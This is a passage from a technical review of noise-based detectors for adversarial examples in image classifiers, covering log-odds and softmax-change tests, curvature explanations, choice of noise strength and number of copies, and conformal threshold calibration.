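In the top row, noise removes two fifths of the gap, but the classifier's confidence stays above 99.999%. A clean image whose gap shrinks from 2 to 1.7 has a Δ of 0.07, thousands of times higher than that of the attacked image in the top row. Any threshold on Δ low enough to flag the attacked image would also flag this clean one.

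Yu and colleagues point out that an attack can also become easier to detect when it pushes the classifier towards complete certainty, because this increases Δ. With two classes, if noise reduces the wrong class's probability to 0.6, Δ is 0.8 when that probability started at 1, but only 0.2 when it started at 0.7. Extreme confidence helps the defender only if the noise is strong enough to reduce the logit gap to the range where the softmax output changes noticeably.

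*MagNet* (2017) describes the same problem in a detector that compares an image with a reconstruction made by a second network. When the original softmax vector saturated, the reconstruction's vector usually saturated on the same class, so the distance between them was very small. The solution was to divide all logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

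With T = 10, the attacked image's gaps of 20 and 12 become 2 and 1.2, and its Δ rises from 0.00001 to 0.22. For the clean image whose gap shrinks from 2 to 1.7, Δ falls from 0.07 to 0.015, so the attacked image now scores much higher than the clean one.

The best temperature depends on the attack. In *MagNet*'s tests on CIFAR-10, low temperatures worked better on low-confidence adversarial examples, and high temperatures on high-confidence ones. The system used two detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40.

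A very high temperature makes the test resemble a log-odds test without standardisation. With two classes, Δ is then roughly the log-odds shift divided by 2T. With K classes it is roughly

Δ ≈ (1/KT) Σ_k |d_k − d̄|

where d̄ is the average change over all logits. Every class now counts equally, including hundreds of classes on ImageNet that have nothing to do with the picture. At T = 1, softmax gives these classes almost no weight. The defender therefore has to choose a temperature high enough to undo saturation but low enough to keep irrelevant classes from dominating the sum.

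### Comparing the two statistics

The two tests can rank the same attacks differently. The table shows the results of both for the three images from the log-odds examples. The softmax column uses the average noisy logits as if they came from a single noisy copy, and includes only "cat" and "dog" for the Carlini-Wagner image.

| Image | Log-odds score for "dog" | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.2 | 0.07 |
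| Attacked dog, very confident (typical of PGD) | 15.6 | 0.54 |
| Attacked dog, near the boundary (typical of Carlini-Wagner) | 3.4 | 0.77 |

The log-odds test gives the very confident image by far the highest score, while the softmax-change test scores the image near the boundary highest. That image's log-odds moved by only 1.9, but they moved in the range where softmax is most sensitive.

This sensitivity also affects clean images. If the top two classes have a logit gap of only 0.2, a shift of 0.8 produces a Δ of 0.39. False alarms will therefore tend to occur on low-confidence images. The log-odds test treats a shift of 0.8 the same way regardless of the initial gap.

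The softmax-change test has an advantage when many classes are implausible. On the very confident image, "truck" scored almost as high as "dog" in the log-odds test, but its softmax probability rose by only 0.003, compared with 0.268 for "dog". A defender could identify the true class much more easily from the softmax values in this case.

The defender's access to the classifier limits which test they can use. The log-odds test can use softmax values only if they are precise, and many services round them. To three decimals, the softmax vector of the very confident image is (1.000, 0.000, 0.000), and the log-odds are undefined because they require the logarithm of zero. Δ barely changes, since rounding shifts each probability by at most 0.0005. Low-precision arithmetic can also turn small probabilities into zero. In the standard 16-bit format, this happens when a class's logit is more than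 about 17 below the highest.

| What the defender can see | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Only the predicted label | Share of noisy copies that keep the label |
| The label and its confidence | That share, together with the change in top-class confidence |
| Rounded probabilities for all classes | Softmax change |
| Logits or precise probabilities | Log-odds, or softmax change with a temperature |

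Huang and colleagues' detector needs the probability of the original class on every noisy copy, even when the model predicts a different class. A service that reports only the predicted class and its confidence does not provide that probability in those cases.

When logits are available and there are only a few classes, the log-odds test is usually the better choice because it avoids saturation and requires statistics for only a few pairs of classes. It is also feasible with many pairs, as Roth and colleagues showed by running it on ImageNet, but the defender needs enough clean images of every class to estimate each mean and standard deviation. If some classes have few images, a single threshold on Δ is easier to set reliably because images from all classes contribute to it.

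## Why noise shifts many adversarial examples more than clean images

Both tests depend on noise changing the classifier's output more on attacked images than on clean ones. The definition of an adversarial example does not guarantee this, and the log-odds test would not work on a linear classifier.

### A linear classifier

The logits of a linear classifier are weighted sums of the pixel values plus a constant, and so are the pairwise log-odds:

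f_{y,z}(x) = a · x + b

Here a is a vector with one weight for each pixel value. Adding noise changes the log-odds by

g_{y,z}(x, η) = a · η

The change does not depend on the image x. If the noise has zero mean, the average change is zero and its standard deviation is s‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. These values are the same for clean and attacked images, so the log-odds test cannot tell the two apart.

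Noise can still change a linear classifier's labels and softmax values. Suppose s‖a‖ = 1. If the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" are −9, noise almost never reverses the prediction, but if they are −0.1, noise reverses it on 46% of noisy copies. The average shift in log-odds is zero in both cases. The softmax-change test would therefore flag images near the decision boundary, including clean ones, while the log-odds test would detect nothing.

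The share of copies that change label depends only on the noise and on d, the distance from the image to the boundary:

share that change label = Φ(−d/s)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

The same formula, read backwards, gives the distance to the boundary from the error rate on noisy copies. If a linear classifier misclassifies a share q of the noisy copies of an image, then

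d = −s Φ⁻¹(q)

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example in which noise with standard deviation s = 0.1 produces an error rate of 1%, which puts the decision boundary 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is much farther from the original, because small changes to 3,072 colour values add up to a Euclidean length of about s√3072, or 5.54. A classifier that fails on only 1% of random changes of this length therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

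Ford and colleagues then checked how well the formula describes neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples, for which the nearest errors were farther away than predicted. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect, given how often the networks fail on noisy images.

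Part of the link holds for any classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier misclassifies a share q of an image's noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within −s Φ⁻¹(q) of an error. With the numbers above, that distance would be 0.23. A flat boundary already keeps errors as far from typical noisy images as the theorem allows, so moving them farther away requires making fewer errors in noise.

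These results explain why adversarial examples exist near clean images, but not why noise affects adversarial examples more. If the boundary is flat, noise is equally likely to change the labels of two images at the same distance on opposite sides. For example, if the boundary is 0.23 from a clean image and an attacker moves the image 0.46 straight across it, the attacked image is misclassified and lies 0.23 beyond the boundary. With s = 0.1, 99% of each image's noisy copies get the same label as the image itself.

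### Curvature

For a smooth classifier, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the log-odds near x:

f_{y,z}(x + η) ≈ f_{y,z}(x) + ∇f_{y,z}(x) · η + ½ ηᵀHη

The vector ∇f_{y,z}(x) is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Suppose the noise is independent across pixels and has zero mean. The gradient term then averages to zero, as in the linear case. In the last term, the products η_i η_j for different pixels also average to zero, while each η_i² averages to s². This leaves

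E[g_{y,z}(x, η)] ≈ (s²/2) Σ_i ∂²f_{y,z}(x)/∂x_i²

*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) derives the same expression for the effect of Gaussian noise on a loss function. The sum measures how the log-odds curve around the input. It is positive if the log-odds are higher, on average, near the input than at it, as at a local minimum.

The curvature can be small for each colour value and still add up to a shift that matters. With s = 0.05, s²/2 is 0.00125, so a shift of 1 requires second derivatives that sum to 800. That is an average of about 0.26 for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

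An attack tends to end in such a valley because it lowers f_{y,z}, where z is the true class and y is the wrong class that the attack produces. At a minimum of a smooth function, no direction curves downwards, so the second derivatives cannot have a negative sum. This is only a tendency because PGD often stops at the edge of its budget before it reaches a minimum. Clean images do not come from such a minimisation. Roth and colleagues also point out that developers often train classifiers with noise or regularisation, which keeps the log-odds stable around ordinary images.

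The formula explains the direction of the shift better than its size. Many networks use ReLU units, which make the logits piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero except at the kinks where two pieces meet. The average shift comes from noise carrying the input across many of these kinks. For example, the function |u| is straight on both sides of zero, but noise raises its average value at u = 0 from 0 to about 0.8s, a shift proportional to s instead of s².

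Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured curvature directly by computing the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The eigenvalues of this matrix, which give the curvature along its main directions, were on average about ten times higher at adversarial examples than at the original images.

This supports the curvature argument, though not conclusively. They analyze the classifier's confidence, which barely changes where softmax is saturated. Very confident clean images would therefore show little curvature even if their log-odds were strongly curved. They also focus on the largest eigenvalue, but the average shift depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues, where upward and downward curvature can cancel.

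In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) studied the curvature of the decision boundary. Near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Its average curvature was negative near clean images and positive near images altered by the smallest change that flips the label. The researchers used this difference to detect attacks.

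The few curved directions were largely the same for different images, and attacks used them heavily. On one network, projecting an adversarial change onto the 200 most curved directions preserved 64% of its length, compared with 25% for random noise.

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) compared simple networks with more complex ones. They estimated each image's persistence, which they define as the strongest Gaussian noise at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the label. The table shows the average persistence for some of their networks.

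| Network | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, weak regularisation (MNIST) | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Single layer, strong regularisation (MNIST) | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units (MNIST) | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels (MNIST) | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet, pictures of goldfinches) | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

On the single-layer networks, attacked images were more stable than clean ones. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling these networks took such large changes that the images ended up deep inside the wrong class. The pattern reversed in networks with more layers, whose boundaries can curve more. A noise test that works on a deep network could therefore fail on a simple one.

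They also followed a straight line from a picture of a goldfinch to an attacked version that VGG16 classified as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply just where the label changed. If the boundary had been flat, persistence would have been about the same on both sides.

### Adversarial cones

Roth and colleagues moved clean CIFAR-10 images by about the same distance in the direction of a PGD attack and in random directions. The attack direction changed the network's features much more than the random directions did, and much more of the change was along the direction that separates the true class from the wrong one. When they added noise to clean and attacked images, the features of attacked images moved back along this direction more than the features of clean images moved towards any other class. The log-odds test measures this movement.

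"The Odds Are Odd" mapped the region around an attacked image by computing the probability of the true class on planes through the image. Each plane contained the attack direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. When the probabilities were averaged over many planes, the attacked image lay in a narrow, cone-shaped region where the probability was low, with the true class on both sides. The paper calls this region an adversarial cone.

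Noise pushes the image out of the cone mostly at right angles to the attack direction. An attack that changes every colour value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. Noise with s = 0.05 is longer, at about 2.8, but its component along the attack direction has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so it undoes almost none of the attack. Because the order of addition does not matter, adding noise to an attacked image gives the same result as adding the attack to a noisy copy of the clean image. The attacker optimised the change for the clean image, and it works less well on the noisy copy.

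It makes sense that the image shifts towards its true class in particular, because with a budget of 8/255, the distance from an attacked image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset.

Roth and colleagues found that attacked images lay farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean images did. They measured the distance with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest path to the boundary, and the mean was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for clean ones. On average, the label changed 43% of the way from the clean image to the attacked one, so the attack had continued well past the boundary. These results count against the simpler explanation in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), that attacked images are unstable because they lie close to the boundary, where any disturbance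 can change the output.

Closeness to the boundary cannot explain why these PGD examples are detectable, because they are farther from it than the clean images are. If the boundary were flat, noise with s = 0.2 would change the label on about 3% of copies of a PGD example, at a distance of 0.37, and about 9% of copies of a clean image, at 0.27. Closeness is a better explanation for Carlini-Wagner examples, since that attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.

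Roth and colleagues found adversarial cones, whereas Ford and colleagues, who also plotted planes through image space, found boundaries that looked nearly straight. The results probably differ because of how the planes were chosen. Ford and colleagues used planes through a clean image, a PGD error and an error found with random noise. A plane chosen to contain that last kind of error is likely to show a large region of the wrong class. Roth and colleagues chose the perpendicular directions at random, and most random directions lead out of that region.

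### Whether noise restores the true label

If the true class surrounds an attacked image, the right amount of noise might restore the label. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, the true class gained probability but never became the most probable one. *Are Odds Really Odd?* found a range of noise levels at which it did. Both experiments used PGD on CIFAR-10, but they differed in several other ways:

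| | Roth and colleagues | *Are Odds Really Odd?* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7-layer convolutional network | ResNet-56 |
| Goal of the attack | Any wrong class | A chosen wrong class |
| PGD steps | 20 | 50 |
| Loss | Standard PGD loss | Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 50 |

The loss may be the most important difference. Untargeted PGD normally keeps lowering the true class's probability as long as it runs, which can leave that class far below the top class. The targeted Carlini-Wagner loss raises the target's logit and lowers the highest of the others, so it stops pushing the true class down once some third class ranks above it. The true class can then remain among the leading alternatives, where moderate noise may be enough to put it first. Neither experiment varied the loss on its own, so this explanation is untested.

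The size of the attack also matters. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks to make the smallest possible changes, and these attacks reduced accuracy to 0%. Adding noise to the attacked images brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. As they made the attack stronger, the range of noise that restored the label narrowed and eventually disappeared, because the classifier could no longer recognise the image by the time the noise was strong enough to overcome the attack.

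They recovered fewer images from targeted attacks than from untargeted ones. So the use of a targeted attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* probably doesn't explain why noise restored the label there.

Results also vary between images. On VGG16, Bell and colleagues found that as noise increased, the attacked goldfinch's original class became the most common prediction again for a short range of noise levels, before other classes replaced it. For some other images, the original class never became the most common prediction.

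### Confidence and sensitivity to noise

The average change in log-odds is the average log-odds with noise plus the classifier's confidence in y over z before noise. Tramèr and colleagues point out that standard PGD examples have unusually high confidence before noise, while examples made with the smallest possible change to the image have unusually high log-odds with noise.

Neither high confidence nor closeness to the boundary is enough to produce a high score. On a linear classifier, the confidence and the average noisy log-odds cancel. An image with a confidence of 9 has average noisy log-odds of −9, and an image with a confidence of 0.1 has average noisy log-odds of −0.1, even if noise flips the label on nearly half the copies. A confident mistake gets a high score only if noise removes much of the confidence, and a mistake near the boundary gets one only if noise moves the log-odds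 towards the true class more than away from it. Both require the log-odds to curve, so the two terms and the curvature formula are two ways to describe the same shift.

The split also shows why running PGD on noisy copies of the image is not enough for an attacker. Doing so makes the wrong label more stable and lowers the noisy log-odds, but PGD can still drive the confidence far above its usual value on clean images. To get a normal score, an adversarial example needs both normal stability under noise and normal confidence.

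*Are Odds Really Odd?* produced misclassified images within the usual budget of 8/255 that had no adversarial cone and were nearly as stable under noise as clean images. Ordinary attacks on the same network, a ResNet-56, had produced clear cones, so the cones came from the attack's objective. Dziedzic and Krishnan likewise attribute the instability of adversarial examples to the optimisation that creates them. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that in some image-text models, weak noise moves the features of attacked images less than those of clean ones.

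A high score is therefore evidence of a certain kind of attack, but the label can still be wrong when the score is low.

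## Choosing the noise and the number of copies

A defender who runs a noise test has to choose the distribution of the noise, its strength s, the number of noisy copies, and whether to use one kind of noise or several. The strength usually matters most and the distribution least.

### Distribution

Roth and colleagues use Gaussian, uniform and Bernoulli noise. Uniform noise takes any value between −a and a with equal probability, while Bernoulli noise takes one of two values, such as −a and a. A fair comparison has to hold the strength s constant, not a, because s equals a/√3 for uniform noise but equals a for this kind of Bernoulli noise.

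The three distributions probably give similar results at equal s. With s = 0.05 and 3,072 colour values, Gaussian noise has a length of 2.77, give or take about 1%. The length of uniform noise varies even less, and Bernoulli noise always has exactly this length. The curvature formula for the average shift in log-odds depends on s but not on the shape of the distribution, if the noise has zero mean and is independent across pixels.

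Noise can push colour values outside the permitted range, so *Are Odds Really Odd?* clips the noisy copies. A black pixel can then only become brighter, and Gaussian noise raises its average value by about 0.4s. The log-odds test corrects for this shift through μ_{y,z} and σ_{y,z} if the defender clips the same way when measuring them.

### Strength

Papers give noise strength on different scales. *Are Odds Really Odd?* uses colour values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so a strength of 0.1 there is s = 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. This noise has a length of about 2.8 (0.05 × √3072), while an attack with a budget of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74.

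Many classifiers rescale their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If the defender adds noise of 0.05 after this step, it is equivalent to noise of only about 0.0125 in the original image.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* reran the log-odds test on CIFAR-10 with 256 Gaussian copies and a false positive rate of 1%. The attack used the Carlini-Wagner loss with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the detection rate of the fixed rule at four strengths:

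| Strength (−1 to 1 scale) | s (0 to 1 scale) | Length before clipping | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 38.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 96.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 96.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 277 | 96.9% |

The weakest noise changed each colour value by about a sixth as much as the attack could. At this strength, the fixed rule missed most attacks, but the trained detector from the same paper, which also uses the original image's logits, caught 97.8%.

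The high detection rate at strength 10 is misleading. After clipping, more than 90% of the colour values in a noisy copy are at −1 or 1. A value that started at 1 has a 50% chance of ending at 1, compared with about 42% for a value that started at −1, so hardly anything remains of the picture. The classifier's average logits on these copies should be nearly the same for every input.

When the noise is so strong that every image has the same noisy log-odds, the test no longer measures how the classifier behaves near the image. Only the classifier's confidence before noise can then separate clean images from attacked ones. The attack in this experiment aimed for a logit margin of 50, so its adversarial examples are easy to detect by confidence alone. With very strong noise, the test would probably miss a Carlini-Wagner example that stops just across the decision boundary.

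### What the classifier tolerates

Yu and colleagues choose a noise strength, s, that hardly changes the classifier's predictions on clean images. Their ResNet-101 tolerated s = 0.1 on ImageNet, but their VGG-19 tolerated only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. They attribute VGG-19's lower tolerance to a lack of data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and the limited variety of the CIFAR-10 training images.

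Image size could explain much of the difference. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify images by a majority vote over noisy copies and note that larger images tolerate stronger noise. Suppose a defender shrinks a noisy image from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks of 7 by 7. Each block averages 49 independent noise values, which divides the standard deviation by 7. A standard deviation of 0.1 then falls to 0.014, close to the 0.01 that the CIFAR-10 network tolerated.

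How well a classifier handles noisy copies also depends on its training. In an image with thousands of pixels, Gaussian noise almost never leaves a copy close to the original. Cohen and colleagues note that a classifier trained only on clean images may therefore misclassify a moderately noisy copy, which is unlike anything in its training data. They train their classifiers on noisy images for this reason, as Huang and colleagues did for their detector.

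The rule that noise should leave clean predictions almost unchanged suits the softmax-change test, which doesn't otherwise correct for the effect of noise on clean images. The log-odds test subtracts the average change that noise causes on clean images, so it can use stronger noise. On CIFAR-10 it worked well at s = 0.05, five times the level that Yu and colleagues' network tolerated, although the two experiments also used different networks.

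### The size of the attack

The best strength also depends on the attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried strengths from 0.01 to 0.05 on their medical images and found that 0.03 worked best overall. The table shows the best strength for each network and type of image against three gradient attacks, including PGD:

| Images | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
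| Brain scans | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Against DeepFool, a noise level of 0.01 was best for every network. The suggested explanation is that DeepFool makes smaller changes, so weak noise is enough to undo them, and that weak noise also disturbs clean images least.

A defender can tune the noise to an attack only if they know which attack to expect. On chest X-rays, the best noise strength is 0.05 for detecting PGD but 0.01 for DeepFool. If both attacks are plausible, the defender can use a compromise such as 0.03 or run the test at several strengths.

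### Signs of too little or too much noise

If the noise is too weak, the scores of clean and attacked images are both small and overlap almost completely. If it is too strong, both sets of scores are large and may still overlap. In *HASI*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) observed both problems with VGG16 on ImageNet, adding noise inside the network instead of to the pixels. They measured the softmax change Δ on samples of 1,000 images. At a noise level of 10%, the distributions for clean and attacked images were almost identical. At 90%, both had shifted upwards but still had no clear gap between them.

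The scores of clean and attacked images can overlap because the noise is too weak or too strong, and the defender can tell which from the labels the classifier gives noisy clean images. If these labels almost never change and the scores overlap, the noise is probably too weak. If the classifier gets most of the noisy clean images wrong, or puts them all in the same few classes, the noise is too strong. It also helps to check whether the noise moves attacked or clean images more, because in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, weak noise can move attacked images less than clean ones.

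The detection rate can be high even when the noise is too strong, as the result at strength 10 illustrates. To check for excessive noise, the defender can replace each image's average noisy logits with the average over all clean images of the same predicted class. If the detection rate stays the same, the test depends only on the original logits, and the defender could skip the noisy copies.

### Matching the noise to the confidence

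Sometimes no single noise strength works. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that injected errors into VGG16's activations. Fixed error rates below 50% detected very few attacks. An error rate of 100% detected most of them but also flagged about 80% of clean images.

Strong noise changed the output a lot on clean images that the classifier labeled with low confidence, while weak noise barely changed it on adversarial examples that the classifier labeled with very high confidence. Samavatian and colleagues therefore run the classifier once without noise and use stronger noise when its highest logit is unusually high. Their final detector, which randomly drops some of the network's weights, detected an average of 86% of attacks on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet-50, with 6% false positives.

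They justify this design with a formula from Cohen and colleagues for how far an attacker must move an image to change the majority vote over its noisy copies:

R = (s/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to the two most common classes. They are not its softmax values on the original image, so the formula doesn't support the argument for matching noise to confidence. A PGD example can have a softmax value near 1 even if the classifier gives most of its noisy copies another label. A better argument for matching noise to confidence is that it worked in the paper's experiments.

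This adjustment is less necessary for the log-odds test because log-odds do not saturate. A defender who adjusts the noise anyway needs a separate μ_{y,z} and σ_{y,z} for each noise strength.

### The number of copies

Each noisy copy of an image gives a slightly different score. Averaging over m independent copies divides the standard deviation of the sampling error by √m, so using four times as many copies halves it. Clean images still differ from one another in score, however many copies the defender uses.

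The table continues the earlier example, in which images and noise contribute equally to the variance of a standardised log-odds score. The last column gives the threshold that would flag 1% of clean images for a single pair of classes, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| Copies | Sampling error | Standard deviation of clean scores | Threshold for 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
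| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 1.65 |

Going from 1 copy to 16 lowers the threshold by 0.63, but going from 16 to 256 lowers it by only 0.05. This may be why Roth and colleagues saw no large drop in performance with fewer than 256 copies.

Extra copies help most when an image's score is close to the threshold. Almost any single copy of the attacked dog, which had a score of 15.6, would exceed a threshold of 3. The Carlini-Wagner example had a score of 3.4. With a sampling error of 0.71 for a single copy, the test would miss this example 29% of the time using one copy and about 1% of the time using 16.

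Weaker noise requires more copies. In the curvature formula, the average shift is proportional to s², while the random variation between copies is roughly proportional to s. Halving s therefore halves the shift relative to the variation, so the defender needs four times as many copies. Reducing the strength from 0.1 to 0.01 would require 100 times as many, or 25,600 instead of 256. Sampling error may have caused some of the fixed rule's misses at 0.01.

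Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska use eight noisy copies and take the median change, which limits the influence of an unusual draw. But the median can also hide a real effect that appears in fewer than half the copies, such as when noise returns only one copy in five to its true class.

Tests that use only the predicted labels need more copies when the vote is close. If half the copies keep their label, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 copies and 0.5 points with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues let their classifier abstain when the vote was too close, and on ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

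### Computing cost

The computation needed for the log-odds test is proportional to the number of noisy copies, and the other calculations take very little time. With ten kinds of noise and 256 copies for each kind, the classifier has to run 2,561 times per input, including once on the original.

Cohen and colleagues report times for 100,000 noisy copies: 15 seconds with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At those speeds, the test would take about this long per image:

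| Copies | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.04 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 2,560 | 0.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Measuring μ_{y,z} and σ_{y,z} can take far longer, although the defender only does it once. Running 2,560 copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about five hours at the same speed. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, it would take about six weeks. The defender can save most of this time by using only a few copies of each image, because μ_{y,z} and σ_{y,z} describe single draws. But the thresholds apply to averaged scores, so the defender has to set them with the same number of copies as the test uses.

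Stopping early also saves time. Samavatian and colleagues run one noisy pass and stop if Δ is clearly low or clearly high, which settles about 80% of inputs. For the rest, they add passes and average the results until the answer is clear, up to a maximum of 4 or 8 passes. With a maximum of 4, this takes at most about 1.6 noisy passes per input on average. Inputs that remain unclear count as clean, so an attacker only has to keep Δ in the middle range to avoid detection.

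### One kind of noise or several

Roth and colleagues draw their noise strengths from a logarithmic scale. They make 256 noisy copies of the image for each combination of noise distribution and strength, run a separate test for each combination, and flag the image if a majority of the tests flag it. Using only the best combination and fewer copies made the test about ten times faster without greatly reducing performance.

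Tramèr and colleagues report that the detector's released code can use either a single Gaussian noise source or ten Gaussian and uniform sources with different variances. The ten-source version has the same false positive rate at lower thresholds, because it flags a clean image only if the image fails most of the tests. If the ten tests were independent and at least six had to agree, each could flag about 22% of clean images while the vote flagged only 1%. In practice, the tests will often make mistakes on the same images, so the thresholds cannot be that low.

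If most of the noise sources are strong, a majority vote will miss an attack that is visible only with weak noise, as may happen with DeepFool. A defender could instead flag an image when any one source does, but this requires higher thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. Using more sources also doesn't necessarily make the test harder to evade, since one adaptive attack got past ten sources more often than it got past one.

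## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

A noise test gives each image a score, and the defender chooses how high a score must be to raise an alarm. This threshold determines how many clean images the test flags, which matters most when attacks are rare.

### Clean images alone, or clean and attacked images

A defender can set the threshold for a single-score test, such as the softmax-change test, using only clean images. Lowering the threshold never reduces the detection rate, so a defender who accepts false positives on 1% of clean images should use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit, whatever the attack.

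The log-odds test has 90 thresholds on CIFAR-10, so the defender can divide the 1% false alarm rate among them in many ways. Roth and colleagues choose the thresholds that give the highest detection rate on a held-out set of clean and attacked images, while the whole test flags less than 1% of the clean ones. If most attacked images that the classifier calls "cat" really show dogs, this method can lower the threshold for "dog" and raise the one for "truck". For adaptive attacks and attacks they had not trained on, Roth and colleagues raise the limit from 1% to 5%.

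The drawback is that the thresholds then suit the attack the defender chose. Roth and colleagues calibrated theirs on L∞ attacks, and they expect that calibrating on L2 attacks would have improved their results against the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. Choosing the best of many combinations on one set of images also makes the false positive rate look lower than it will be on new images. This may be why two of their eight networks had false positive rates of 1.4% and 1.9% on clean test images, above the 1% limit.

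### Conformal calibration

Split-conformal calibration sets a single threshold from clean images and guarantees a false positive rate. The defender computes the scores of n clean images, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where α is the target rate:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and a target of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the test flags any input that scores above the 990th smallest calibration score.

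This works because, if a new clean image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The test flags the image only if its score ranks among the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument works for any classifier and any score, and the scores don't need to follow a normal distribution.

A target of 1% requires at least 99 calibration images. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the test cannot flag anything. The defender must also fix the score before calibrating, so the calibration images cannot be ones used to train the classifier or estimate μ_{y,z} and σ_{y,z}. Yun and colleagues, for example, used 40,000 clean images to train their detector's components, 5,000 to normalise its scores and another 5,000 to set the threshold.

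The calibration images do not need labels. Kalita and Singh, who use a similar rule to predict which images will keep their label, point out that any unlabelled sample from where the model is used will do. For an attack detector, though, that sample may contain attacks. If ten of the 999 images were attacked and had very high scores, they would raise the threshold to about the score of an attacked image, and the test would then miss most attacks of that kind.

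### Unlucky calibration sets

The 1% guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this average is of little use to a defender with only one calibration set to use for many inputs. With 999 calibration images, the actual false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across calibration sets. It exceeds 1% for almost half of them and 1.6% for about one in twenty.

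Yun and colleagues measured this variation on CIFAR-10 by repeatedly drawing calibration sets of different sizes, with a target of 5%:

| Calibration images | Average false positive rate | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 | 5.76% |

They drew all the sets from the same 5,000 images, so the larger sets overlap and the last rows understate the variation.

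A defender who wants more certainty can use a stricter rule, which Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, apply to detectors for CLIP. It limits the probability δ of drawing a calibration set whose threshold exceeds the target rate. The threshold is again the k-th smallest score, but k is now the smallest number for which

P[Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k] ≤ δ

With 999 images, a 1% target and δ = 5%, k is 995 instead of 990. The test then flags 0.5% of clean images on average but misses more attacks. This rule needs at least 299 images for a 1% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target. Wan and Yang used 50,000 images and a 0.1% target, and all eight detectors in their main comparison flagged less than 0.1% of 100,000 new clean images.

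### Many classes, many chances of a false alarm

On CIFAR-10, the log-odds test amounts to nine tests per image, since a high score for any class raises an alarm. If each flags 1% of clean images and the tests are independent, the share of clean images with at least one flag is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%

To bring the total down to 1%, each test may flag only about 0.11%.

The tests are not independent. A fall in the logit of the predicted class raises all nine scores, so false alarms tend to fall on the same images. The total false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 8.6%, and it cannot exceed 9% however the tests are related. Roth and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their 1% limit to the whole test.

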